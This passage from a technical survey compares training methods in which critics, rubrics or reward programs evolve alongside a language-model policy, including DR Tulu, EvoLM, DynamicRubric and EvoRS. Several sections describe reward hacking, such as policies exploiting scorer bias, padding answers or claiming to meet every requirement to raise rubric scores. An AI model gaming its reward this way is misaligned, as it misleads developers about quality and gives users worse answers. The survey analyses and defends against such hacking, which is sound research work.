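The two targets can reward different critiques of the same answer. Suppose the policy gets a physics problem wrong because of a sign error. A critic trained to be right is rewarded for calling the answer wrong, even if that doesn't help the policy fix it. A critic trained to be useful might say the error is in the units. If the policy then finds the sign error while rechecking the units, the critic gets full credit for a false diagnosis, but it would get none for a true diagnosis that the policy couldn't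 act on. ECHO also allows only one second attempt per critique, so the critic's reward depends partly on the policy's luck. ECHO's critiques may be good advice, but they don't reliably identify what went wrong.

A useful critic also inherits the faults of the scorer that measures improvement. ECHO prompts its critic to treat the official score as correct. In DeepSearch, the scorer is sensitive to the answer's format, and Li and colleagues suspect that ECHO's fast early progress there came from fixing format errors. Some of the 4B model's 14-point lead over GRPO in that environment may therefore reflect better formatting more than better searching. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the scorer is biased, the critic could learn to help the policy exploit the bias.

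Training on correctness avoids that problem if the answer key is sound, but the key usually covers only the final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks can score a guess with made-up reasoning as highly as careful reasoning. A critic trained on those scores could learn to treat the two as equally good, and then apply that standard to essays, where the reasoning may be most of what matters.

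The supply of useful examples may also shrink. Moonshot AI chose mathematics and logic problems that were moderately difficult for K2 before reinforcement learning. As the policy improves, more of its answers to them will be correct, leaving the critic fewer mistakes to learn from. The critic still has to judge answers to open-ended prompts, so it may get the least correction when the policy has moved furthest from the answers in the original preference data.

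Li and colleagues suggest merging ECHO's scorer and critic into one model, which would simplify training and keep the advice consistent with the scores. But the fixed scorer stops the critic from earning credit through inflated scores. If updates to the merged model also changed its scoring, the critic could look more useful simply because second attempts were being scored more leniently.

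## Rubrics rewritten from the model's latest answers: DR Tulu

Kimi K2 and ECHO adapt their evaluation by retraining a critic, while DR Tulu keeps its judge fixed and changes the written criteria that the judge applies. DR Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, first released in November 2025, that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long report with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) call the training method reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. GPT-4.1 writes new criteria during training and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applies them. Training updates neither of these models, whereas systems such as EvoLM also train the model that writes the criteria.

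### How the list of criteria changes

Before training, the system searches for documents on each question and gives them to a language model, which writes an initial set of criteria. These stay in use until training ends. (About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came with a rubric from an existing dataset, which takes the place of the initial set.)

Each time a question comes up, the policy writes eight reports. GPT-4.1 receives the reports, the searches used to write them and the current criteria, and proposes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or newly found information that the list doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalize faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. Suppose the question is whether a city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. If two reports include figures on how far electric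 buses travel in freezing weather, a new positive criterion could reward including those figures. If three reports paste in whole paragraphs from their sources, a new negative criterion could penalize the copying.

The judge gives each report a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The report's score is:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

A rubric might have four positive criteria, each with a weight of 1, and a negative criterion with a weight of −1 that penalizes pasting in sources. A report that gets 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on the positive criteria but pastes in its sources scores (2.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.375. Without the pasting, it would score 0.625. The full reward also includes components for format, searching and citations, and GRPO uses it to update the policy.

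New criteria count towards the reward immediately, and the system filters them only after it has scored the reports. For each criterion added during training, it calculates the standard deviation of its eight marks. It deletes any criterion with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the five with the highest values. The initial criteria are exempt from this rule.

Deleting a criterion on which all eight reports tie does no harm at that step, because a tie gives GRPO no difference to learn from. But the deletion may do harm later. Once the policy stops pasting in its sources, the reports tie on the criterion against pasting, so the loop deletes it. If the policy then starts pasting again, nothing penalizes this until GPT-4.1 writes another criterion against it.

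The final run lasted 4,000 steps and went through the questions about 14.5 times, so each question came up roughly once every 276 steps. When a question comes up again, the criteria kept from its last visit are therefore ones that distinguished between reports the policy wrote a few hundred steps earlier, and only the new criteria are based on its current reports.

### What the experiments compared

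Shao and colleagues first checked how concrete the criteria were. They called a criterion assertive if it stated specifically what the report should contain. For example, "The response should discuss benchmarks" is not assertive because it doesn't name the benchmarks. A version of GPT-4o with web search classified the criteria and checked the facts in the assertive ones.

| Type of rubric | Share assertive | Factual accuracy |
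|---|---|---|
| General (the same for every question) | 0 | – |
| Closed-book (written for each question without a search) | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Initial (written after a search) | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Evolving (written from reports and their searches) | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Access to search results more than doubled the share of assertive criteria, but updating the criteria during training didn't raise it further. The checker was instructed not to lower the accuracy score for claims it couldn't verify, so the perfect score means only that it found no false claims, not that it confirmed all of them.

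A small experiment tested whether new criteria can catch an unexpected fault. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The initial rubric's only criterion was to mention the paper that first proposed the technique. Some of the answers contained Python code. In the run with evolving rubrics, a negative criterion against irrelevant code was added, and such answers became rarer than in the run with the fixed rubric. The experiment shows how the method can work, but it covers only one question, and the fixed rubric did not reward prose over code.

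Two larger comparisons measured the effect on the agent. In the first, the rubrics stayed fixed. Three runs of 500 steps started from the same model, which averaged 54.7 across four benchmarks. General rubrics raised the average to 54.8, closed-book rubrics to 55.6 and search-based rubrics to 56.7. The advantage of searching came mostly from a medical benchmark, where search-based rubrics led to a score of 37.9 and closed-book rubrics to 34.8. On questions about scientific literature, which were the most similar to the training questions, closed-book rubrics did slightly better (83.2 against 82.8).

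The second comparison trained for 2,500 steps with and without evolving criteria added to the search-based ones. The average was up to 2 points lower without the evolving criteria, and the gap widened as training went on, as one would expect if fixed criteria gradually become less useful. But the effect is modest compared with the benefit of reinforcement learning as a whole, which raised the final agent's average from 53.9 to 65.6 in a longer run. The evolving version also had more criteria as well as newer ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of number and newness. A stricter control would take the same number of extra criteria from the starting policy's reports and then freeze them.

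### Two other ways to keep or drop criteria

Something close to that control exists for a related method. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from rubrics written by people. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from a comparison policy. It turns the differences into new criteria, and a second pass removes duplicates, leaving about eight criteria.

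The human-written criteria always stay, but the list of added criteria starts empty at each step, so none carry over from the previous step. The same answer can still get a different score later in training, because the updated policy supplies different answers for the comparison.

As a control, Rezaei and colleagues also drew extra criteria from single answers by the starting policy. These criteria add to the rubric but don't adapt to the policy as it changes.

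| Criteria used to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | General test rubrics, score | AlpacaEval, win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | GPQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (starting policy for comparison) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
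| Plus criteria from pairs (previous policy for comparison) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

On test rubrics written by people, the extra criteria from single answers gave nearly all of the improvement. Criteria from pairs of answers did better on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction-following, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Comparing the current policy's answers with those of the previous policy, which is almost identical, worked about as well as comparing them with the starting policy's. So the benefit of pairs may come mainly from seeing two answers side by side, and less from tracking how the policy has changed.

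Correcting for length also removes much of the gain on AlpacaEval. Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but barely changed the length-corrected rate. Pairwise criteria then added 7.6 or 8.6 points to the ordinary rate, but only 3.5 or 2.4 to the corrected one.

Neither method tests a new criterion against known good and bad answers before using it. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test. Its agent predicts the applicable law, the charge and the prison term in Chinese criminal cases, and rubrics score the searches the agent makes along the way. In one example, where a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it, a search for the elements of fraud is too vague. It is better to search for whether the victim meant to hand over the property, because that separates fraud from theft.

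LegalEvolver ranks attempts at the same case by comparing them with the actual court judgment. A fully correct prediction ranks above one with the wrong prison term, which ranks above one with the wrong law or charge. A language model compares better and worse attempts and proposes criteria for scoring the searches. LegalEvolver keeps only the criteria that consistently give higher scores to the better attempt's searches on held-out pairs of attempts. After each round of policy training, the language model proposes new criteria from new attempts, and LegalEvolver retests the old criteria along with the new ones.

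With the same number of training steps, training with evolving rubrics gave an average score of 61.53 across the legal benchmarks, compared with 60.38 for fixed rubrics and 59.93 for no rubric reward. The differences are small and there is only one figure for each condition, but they fit the idea that updating the criteria helps.

A better prediction doesn't prove that the search was better, since an agent can reach the right charge after a poor search. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem with pairs in which they rewrote one search and left everything before it unchanged. A useful new criterion may also fail the test if it targets a mistake that appears only later in training. The test pairs come from attempts made before reinforcement learning began, so they may contain too few examples of that mistake.

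### A criterion can separate answers without measuring quality

A criterion discriminates if the current answers get different marks on it. It is valid if the answers with better marks are better. DR Tulu's retention rule measures only discrimination. For validity, the method relies on GPT-4.1 to follow its instructions to write criteria that separate high-quality from low-quality answers.

Ranking by standard deviation can favour the wrong criteria. If four of the eight reports use section headings, a criterion about headings has a standard deviation of 0.50. If only one report contains an invented statistic, the criterion that catches it has a standard deviation of 0.33. Five style criteria that split the reports evenly would be enough to push it off the list.

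An unreliable criterion can also rank highly. If its wording is so vague that the judge gives 0 or 1 more or less at random, the marks will often split about evenly. Scoring the same reports twice would reveal the problem, because the marks would change. But a criterion about headings would still pass this test, so consistent marks don't establish that a criterion is valid either.

Rezaei and colleagues give a formal argument for adding criteria, and it depends on the same distinction. They suppose that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of its marks on some complete list of criteria, of which the rubric contains only a part. The difference between the ideal policy update and the actual one then has an upper limit:

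difference ≤ *C* × (sum of the missing criteria's weights)

Here *C* depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters, and all the criteria's weights count as positive. If two criteria are missing, with weights of 3 and 2, the limit is 5*C*. Finding the criterion with weight 3 lowers the limit to 2*C*.

The proof assumes that each added criterion belongs on the complete list and has the right weight. If the rubric gains an irrelevant criterion with a weight of 4, the same reasoning raises the limit from 5*C* to 9*C*. The actual difference could be much smaller than the limit, but the result doesn't support adding a criterion just because it separates the current answers.

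DR Tulu's training shows that a model can get a high rubric reward while writing poor reports. Starting reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, without first training it on example research sessions, led to a higher training reward but much lower benchmark scores. Shao and colleagues suggest several causes, including reward hacking and a judge that picks out irrelevant features when all the reports are poor. The two runs also generated different evolving criteria, so their total rewards were not on quite the same scale. Within a single run, checkpoints with higher rewards usually had better benchmark results.

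### How far retrieved evidence reaches

Search results help make the criteria valid where quality depends on facts. GPT-4.1 receives the results of eight separate searches, while the policy writes each report using only the search it ran for that report. A criterion can therefore require a specific finding that only one of the eight reports includes, and the judge can check for it without knowing the subject.

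But the criteria can only include what some search has found. If the initial search and all eight reports miss an important study, the criteria probably won't include it. If they all rely on the same mistaken page, the rubric may reward the mistake. Search results also change over time. When Shao and colleagues repeated 100 searches after a short interval, an average of 7.67 of the top ten results were the same, and after a week, 6.01 were. The initial criteria stay in use throughout training, so they still partly reflect what the search happened to return on one day.

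Documents are also less useful for deciding what matters. They can confirm that a bus loses range in winter, but they may not settle whether the report should give that more space than the cost of charging stations. That choice still depends on the model that writes the criteria.

The judge's prompt contains only the question, the report and the criterion, not the retrieved documents, so a false claim that no criterion mentions can pass unnoticed. DR Tulu has a separate citation reward that checks claims against the passages they cite. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and was slowing training. A comparison up to step 1,300 showed no harm from this, but they switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. The evolving rubrics had stayed in use throughout and had not prevented the decline.

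## A trained rubric writer: EvoLM and DynamicRubric

Unlike DR Tulu, EvoLM (May 2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) defines a useful rubric as one that helps a judge give the better of two answers a higher score, and rewards the model for writing such rubrics.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B both answers questions and writes rubrics, with a different prompt for each job. For each question, it writes a few weighted criteria. A frozen judge, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, applies them and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Qwen3-8B is given only the question when it writes a rubric, whereas GPT-4.1 in DR Tulu is also given the answers.

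Training alternates between answering questions and writing rubrics, switching every 50 steps. In a policy phase, GRPO trains the model to answer, using the judge's scores as the reward. In a generator phase, the model writes eight rubrics for one question, the judge scores the same two answers under each rubric, and GRPO gives the highest reward to the rubrics under which the better answer leads by the most. Li and colleagues describe the generator as frozen during the policy phase. That would require a saved copy of the model, because the model uses the same weights for both jobs and each policy update also changes how it writes rubrics. A variant with two separate models produced a policy with the same average score.

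### A reward for ranking two answers correctly

*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, an ICLR 2026 abstract of the same work, gives the simplest version of the reward. The generator earns 1 if its rubric leads the judge to rank the pair correctly, and 0 otherwise. The main experiment in the full paper also counts the size of the difference:

reward = 0.7 × (better answer's score − worse answer's score) + 0.3 × format

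The format term is 1 if the rubric follows the layout that the judge needs, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the question is what an £80 jacket costs with 25% off. The better answer says £60. The worse one says £55, with neat but mistaken working. Three rubrics, all in the right format, might lead to these scores:

| Main criterion in the rubric | Better answer | Worse answer | 0-or-1 reward | Reward with margin |
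|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the working clearly | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Calculates the discount correctly | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Gives £60 as the price | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.86 |

The 0-or-1 reward is the same for the last two rubrics. The margin is larger for the one that names the price, because a small judge can check for "£60" more reliably than it can check a calculation.

The margin is a simpler replacement for a reward that Li and colleagues derive from probability theory. They treat the rubric as a hidden explanation of why one answer is preferable and set the probability that the better answer wins at 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). The derived reward is the logarithm of this probability, and they add a separate penalty if the rubrics move away from what the original model would write. The logarithm gives more reward for correcting a wrong order than for widening the margin when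 the order is already right. Raising the margin from −1 to 0 adds 0.62 to the reward, while raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.38. With the plain margin as the reward, both changes add the same amount.

### Pairs without human labels

The reward needs pairs of answers with one marked as better, and EvoLM builds these pairs from the policy's own answers. Its main method, temporal contrast, pairs a current answer with one the policy gave to the same question 20 to 100 training steps earlier, and marks the current one as better.

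Li and colleagues also tested two ways of pairing answers that don't depend on the answers' age. In one, the model reads an answer, guesses the question and answers the guessed question. The original answer counts as better because the new one may miss part of the real question. In the other, the model answers once with a rubric in its prompt and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. The paper's description of the method has all three kinds of pair active by default, but its appendix and table of variants give temporal contrast alone as the main setting.

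### How the trained rubrics compared

The main comparison trained Qwen3-8B for 500 policy steps with each of several reward sources. Two of the runs were sequential, training the generator first with the policy frozen and then training the policy with the finished generator. The policy average covers 12 benchmarks, including HumanEval+ (programming) and AlpacaEval (open-ended answers). RewardBench-2 tests the evaluator. Most of its questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

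| Source of reward | RewardBench-2 | Policy average | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 |
| Sequential, guessed-question pairs | 47.2 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 41.1 |
| Sequential, pairs with and without a rubric | 46.0 | 68.3 | 80.2 | 35.1 |
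| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 |

On RewardBench-2, EvoLM's rubrics beat GPT-4.1's by 9.4 points (the abstract reports a relative gain of 25.7%) when the same small judge applied both. EvoLM also produced the best policy, but its lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes almost entirely from HumanEval+. Without that benchmark, the average is 67.7 with EvoLM's rubrics and 67.4 with GPT-4.1's. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended answers in the set, rubrics from GPT-4.1 and from the untrained Qwen3-8B both did better than EvoLM's. This is a weak result for the method, because developers most need rubrics for open-ended answers.

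The lead over sequential training is also small. EvoLM's 1.0-point advantage over the better sequential run partly reflects different training pairs, since temporal contrast isn't possible while the policy is frozen. When both used guessed-question pairs, alternating training averaged 68.6 and sequential training 68.0. When both used pairs written with and without a rubric, the averages were 68.6 and 68.3. These are single figures without error bars, and differences this small could be noise. The ICLR abstract has a similar comparison, with 69.5 for alternating training and 68.4 to 68.7 for sequential.

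The scalar reward model was by far the best evaluator on RewardBench-2 but produced a much worse policy than any other evaluator. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization and argue that co-evolving rubrics avoid it because they adapt to the policy. But the untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics never adapted, and they still produced a policy 7.8 points better than the reward model's. Most of EvoLM's 9.6-point advantage over the reward model therefore seems to come from using written criteria, rather than from adapting them.

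The policy's average score is also a poor measure of the state of the rubrics. In a run with the 0-or-1 reward and no format term, the share of correctly formatted rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%, but the policy still averaged 69.5, slightly more than the main run's 69.3.

### Criteria that contain the answer

Training made the criteria longer and more specific. For a test question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as calculating the maximum area correctly. The trained generator put 80% of the weight on a criterion that gives the answer, 144. Across 100 test questions, training raised the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value from 6.9% to 19.3%. The share that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%.

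Li and colleagues present this as a strategy that the generator discovered, but it comes partly from the prompt, which instructs the generator to make the correct answer a criterion for questions with short, checkable answers and suggests a weight of 0.8. The rubric for the rectangle already contained 144 at step 100.

In EvoLM, the generator writes an answer into the rubric before the judge reads the policy's answer. This resembles the fix in the self-play experiment on math problems, where a judge made far fewer mistakes when it had to commit to its own answer first. It also has the same limit. The generator and the policy are the same model, so if it misunderstands a problem, it may write a wrong number into the rubric and then reward itself for giving that number.

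### Whether the newer answer is better

Temporal contrast assumes that the policy improves as it trains. The paper doesn't measure how often the newer answer in a pair is better. If the policy develops a flaw during training, newer answers will show it more often than older ones, and the generator can earn reward by writing a criterion that favours it.

Take a criterion that an answer either passes or fails, and suppose the judge applies it perfectly. Over many pairs, it earns an average margin of:

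average margin = share of newer answers that pass − share of older answers that pass

The temporal-contrast reward favours criteria that measure whatever has changed most between the older and newer answers, whether or not it matters. Suppose 80% of the older answers and 82% of the newer ones are correct. A criterion for correctness then has an average margin of 0.02. If the share of answers that end by repeating their main points rises from 20% to 70% over the same steps, a criterion that asks for a closing summary has an average margin of 0.50, 25 times as large.

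The generator can't copy the habit from the answers, because it never sees them. But a criterion for a closing summary fits almost any question, so the generator could learn to include one by trial and error. The next policy phase would then reward closing summaries. Once nearly all old and new answers have one, the margin falls to zero and the generator stops getting reward for the criterion. The policy would still have the habit, and temporal contrast would have no pairs that penalize it.

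Several features of EvoLM may limit this problem, but none of them tests the assumption. The judge is frozen, so it can't start favouring summaries on its own, though it will still apply a bad criterion that the generator gives it. A small penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The minimum gap of 20 steps avoids pairs of nearly identical answers, but a longer gap also gives a habit more time to spread. Li and colleagues got a policy average of 68.6 with gaps of 5 to 20 steps and 68.9 with gaps of 100 to 300, so the average isn't very sensitive to the gap. Adding the two kinds of pair that don't depend on age would be a natural defence. Training on all three kinds raised the RewardBench-2 score to 49.3 but gave a policy average of 67.8, the lowest of any choice of pairs.

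Some evidence suggests that the generator learned more than what was new. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank research reports from two versions of DR Tulu using rubrics written by human experts. With the small judge, EvoLM's rubrics agreed with that ranking on 58.4% of pairs of health answers, compared with 53.0% for rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B and 52.5% for rubrics from GPT-4.1. On a set of research questions, the figures were 59.3%, 57.2% and 51.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the rubrics carry over to other models' answers, but only modestly.

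A more direct check would use training questions with known answers and count how often the newer answer is right and the older one wrong, and how often the reverse happens. The counts would show how reliable the labels are for those questions, though checking the labels for essays would still require human readers.

### DynamicRubric: a generator that reads the answers

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, a July 2026 preprint from researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat, starts from the idea that a policy gains more from shifting probability to a better answer when the gap between the two scores is larger. If the policy moves 1% of its probability from an answer that scores 0.6 to one that scores 0.9, its expected score rises by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. If both answers score 0.9, the same move leaves the expected score unchanged.

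To avoid such ties, DynamicRubric's generator reads eight of the current policy's answers before it writes its criteria. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen judge checks each answer against the criteria, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The generator and the policy start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B.

One part of the generator's reward is for separating the current answers. Each criterion contributes, in proportion to its weight:

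separation = share of answers that pass × share that fail

A criterion scores 0.25 if four of the eight answers pass it and 0.11 if only one does. As with DR Tulu's rule for keeping criteria, an even split earns the most, whether or not it reflects differences in quality. Reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged.

The other part of the reward favors criteria that lead the judge to rank answers correctly. The training data come from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each question. The generator writes its criteria without seeing these answers. The judge then scores the answers with those criteria, and the generator gets a higher reward if the scores follow the ranking. Mistakes near the top of the ranking lower the reward most. The ranking is an external anchor, although GPT-4 produced it, not people.

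Nectar's answers don't change during training, which gives DynamicRubric some protection that temporal contrast lacks. The ranking rewards a criterion that favours closing summaries only if the higher-ranked answers tend to have them. If none of the seven answers has a summary, the criterion only shrinks the differences between their scores. But it could still get the separation reward while closing summaries are spreading through the policy's answers.

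The researchers tested each part of the reward alone. Average accuracy on six preference benchmarks was 58.1% with both parts, 56.9% with separation alone and 52.7% with the ranking alone. Separation alone doesn't reward scoring better answers higher, but the generator's prompt provides some direction by asking for questions to which "yes" is the good answer. The accuracy measure also counts ties as errors, so breaking ties raises it even if the ranking of the other answers is no better. On one benchmark, training raised the rate of picking the best answer from 17.8% to 51.2%, while nDCG, which measures the quality of the whole ranking, rose only from 0.894 to 0.898.

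### Training on old answers and on current ones

DynamicRubric's most useful experiment separates the two updates that co-evolution combines. The researchers first trained the generator on answers from the original policy, then used that generator to train the policy.

To test the generator's update, the researchers trained the generator further on answers from either the original policy or the current policy. The current policy's answers improved it more, and the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse. Both versions started from the same generator, so the comparison is good evidence that current answers make better training data for an evaluator. The researchers report these results only in a chart, for one model and one round.

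To test the policy's update, the researchers trained the once-trained policy further with either the old generator or the one updated on current answers. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four writing and instruction benchmarks. They attribute the difference to the old criteria no longer suiting the new answers. But the updated generator had also received more training, which could have made it better for any policy. A fairer comparison would use a generator given the extra training on old answers. They trained one but don't report a policy trained with it.

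### Small generators against larger evaluators

As an evaluator, the trained 8-billion-parameter generator was more accurate on all six preference benchmarks than both an untrained Qwen3-32B writing the same kind of rubric and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, was more accurate than the generator on four of the six, including RM-Bench, where it scored 85.2% against the generator's 69.8%. A separate 30-billion-parameter judge, not counted in the 8 billion, applied the rubrics in these tests. With Qwen3-8B as the judge instead, accuracy was 0.3 to 4.7 points lower.

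The policies show a different order. Each row below is Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the answers:

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron reward model (70B) | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235B model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
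| DynamicRubric (8B generator) | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric also came first on all four when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Nemotron had high accuracy but barely improved the policy, much like the reward model in EvoLM's comparison. Both results suggest that an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of preferences poorly predicts how well it will train a policy.

Besides being larger, the 235-billion-parameter model wrote its rubrics from the question alone, while DynamicRubric's generator read the policy's answers. The table doesn't include a policy trained with an untrained 8B generator that also read the answers, so it doesn't show how much the generator's training contributed. It also doesn't report the length of the answers, and model judges often favour long ones.

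The researchers report that a model they trained with DynamicRubric now handles all traffic for AI answers in WeChat Search, which they put at tens of millions of requests a day. In a live test against the previous production model, they found statistically significant increases in the number of searches, the time users spent and positive user actions, but they withhold the figures as confidential. More searches and more time could mean that people found the answers useful, or that they needed longer to find what they wanted. The test compares two whole models, so it doesn't show how much updating the evaluator contributed to the increases.

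*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, June 2026 preprint) updates the generator and the policy within every training step, whereas EvoLM and DynamicRubric alternate between longer phases. The policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. The generator is rewarded for rubrics that spread the scores out, cover varied criteria, resemble a rubric written in advance, and help the policy revise its answers. The preprint calls this adversarial, although the generator is not rewarded for low scores as such. On a set of hard medical questions, Qwen3-4B earned 36.6% of the available points after this training, compared with 27.8% after training with the prewritten rubrics alone and 22.5% before training. A version trained without the prewritten rubrics still reached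 34.0%. But on FollowBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, that version satisfied every constraint in only 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model and 53.9% for the full system. Training on the prewritten rubrics alone caused a similar fall, to 32.5%, so the lack of prewritten rubrics may not be the only cause. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, and warn that a generator and a policy built from the same model may reinforce each other's biases.

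## A reward program revised by an agent: EvoRS

During training, EvoLM and DynamicRubric learn to write better criteria, but neither changes how a judge's verdicts become a reward. EvoRS, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, also revises the scoring mechanisms and the rule that combines their scores. A frozen Qwen3.5-27B judge scores the answers, and an agent running on GPT-5.4, whose weights are also fixed, edits the small program that specifies what the judge assesses and how its scores become a reward.

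### The reward graph

The program is a graph of steps, called nodes, that run in order and never loop back. A scoring node gives the judge a question, one answer and some criteria, and turns the judge's reply into a number between 0 and 1. A combining node calculates the reward from those numbers without reading the answer. Training starts with a single scoring node that averages marks on a fixed list of criteria. The agent can add, edit or remove nodes, up to a limit of ten.

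Each scoring mechanism misses different faults, so the choice of mechanism matters. Li and colleagues scored 20 pieces of writing that contained false signs of expertise, such as invented figures or institutions. A checklist gave them 0.96 on average, continuous marks gave 0.71, and a mechanism that deducts points for flaws gave 0.42. The checklist gave a lower average, 0.72, to answers that left out something the user had asked for. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the general weakness: a reward that counts the desired items in an answer doesn't fall when the answer also includes a lot of poor material.

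Deductions have the opposite weakness, since one wrongly detected fault can ruin a good answer's score. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences between answers, but the result depends on which answers are paired and sometimes on the order in which the judge reads them. EvoRS scores each answer separately during training and uses pairwise comparisons only for analysis.

Training also affects scoring mechanisms differently. In a run with a fixed rubric for each question, the share of questions on which all answers tied rose from 19% at the start to 53% at step 120 under checklist scoring, but fell from 50% to 34% under continuous scoring. So continuous scoring doesn't always get worse at separating answers, although the paper emphasizes that failure.

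### Why a new criterion may not be enough

Suppose the policy has learned to fill its essays with unsupported statistics, and the agent is trying to stop this. The numbers below are invented for illustration and compare such an essay with a plainer, honest one.

| | Essay with unsupported statistics | Honest essay |
|---|---|---|
| Average on six existing criteria | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Mark on a new criterion for supported claims | 0.30 | 0.80 |
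| Average on all seven criteria | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Penalty multiplier | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average on the six criteria × multiplier | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The essay with the unsupported statistics loses marks on the new criterion, but the other six marks dilute the loss and it still scores higher. GRPO would keep training the policy to write essays like it. The penalty reverses the ranking. A very large weight on the seventh criterion would also reverse it, but that criterion would then dominate the score of every essay, including those with no statistics.

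In one writing run, the agent made such a change at step 15, adding a node that checked for leftover template text and similar faults. It multiplied the existing score by the node's result, so the node could lower a reward but never raise it. Later revisions made the node penalize dense, unsupported figures too. As in DR Tulu, the judge has no sources to check the figures against, so a policy trained with this penalty might also learn to leave out accurate ones.

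Other work has found serious damage from rewards that simply add up criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised rubric coverage by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28, as scored by the same judge. The training reward left out the criteria that revealed the decline, so the rubric had gaps as well as a weak way of combining marks.

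### Three kinds of failure

The agent looks for hacked scores, missing coverage and scores that no longer separate answers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines hacking as training that raises the bias. For example, an answer may score higher just for saying that it meets every requirement.

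The reward system lacks coverage when the policy starts to produce answers that differ in ways the system doesn't measure. In a roleplay run, the agent found long, polished replies that scored highly even though nothing happened in the scene. For one question, four quite different continuations scored within about 0.01 of each other. The agent rewrote the instructions for generating criteria to reward replies that had consequences for the scene and to give less credit for private planning and catchphrases.

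If all the answers to a question get nearly the same score, the criteria may be too general, which calls for new criteria, or the scorer may be giving everything high marks, which calls for a new scoring mechanism. *CARE* (2026) makes a similar distinction within rubrics between a criterion with a loophole, which needs rewriting, and a new kind of hacking that no criterion addresses, which needs a new criterion.

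### One revision

Every five training steps, the agent receives recent rollouts, the scores from each node, the current graph and notes from earlier revisions. It identifies the main failure and proposes several limited changes. It can edit the graph only through a fixed set of operations, and it can't replace the main scorer with one of a different type. If it finds no clear problem, it makes no changes.

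The current system and the proposed ones then score the same recorded answers, a procedure called matched replay. By default it covers twelve questions: three with low scores, three with high scores, three with widely spread scores and three chosen at random. Each question has four answers, so each system scores 48 answers.

A proposal fails if it can't score every answer, if it worsens any of six measures by 0.05 or more, if average health across the measures falls by more than 0.15, or if it leaves the scores with almost no spread. The six measures include stability, bias and the risk of hacking. Among the proposals that pass, the loop picks the one that best corrects the diagnosed failure while leaving the scores of good answers intact. If none improves on the current system, the loop keeps the current system.

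Li and colleagues give an example from writing training for each of the first 14 revision points. Ten ended in a change and four did not. At step 50 the agent proposed a harsher penalty for padding, but replay showed that it would bring the scores too close together. At step 60 it proposed a stricter penalty for answers that mix writing systems, which turned out to penalize good technical answers as well.

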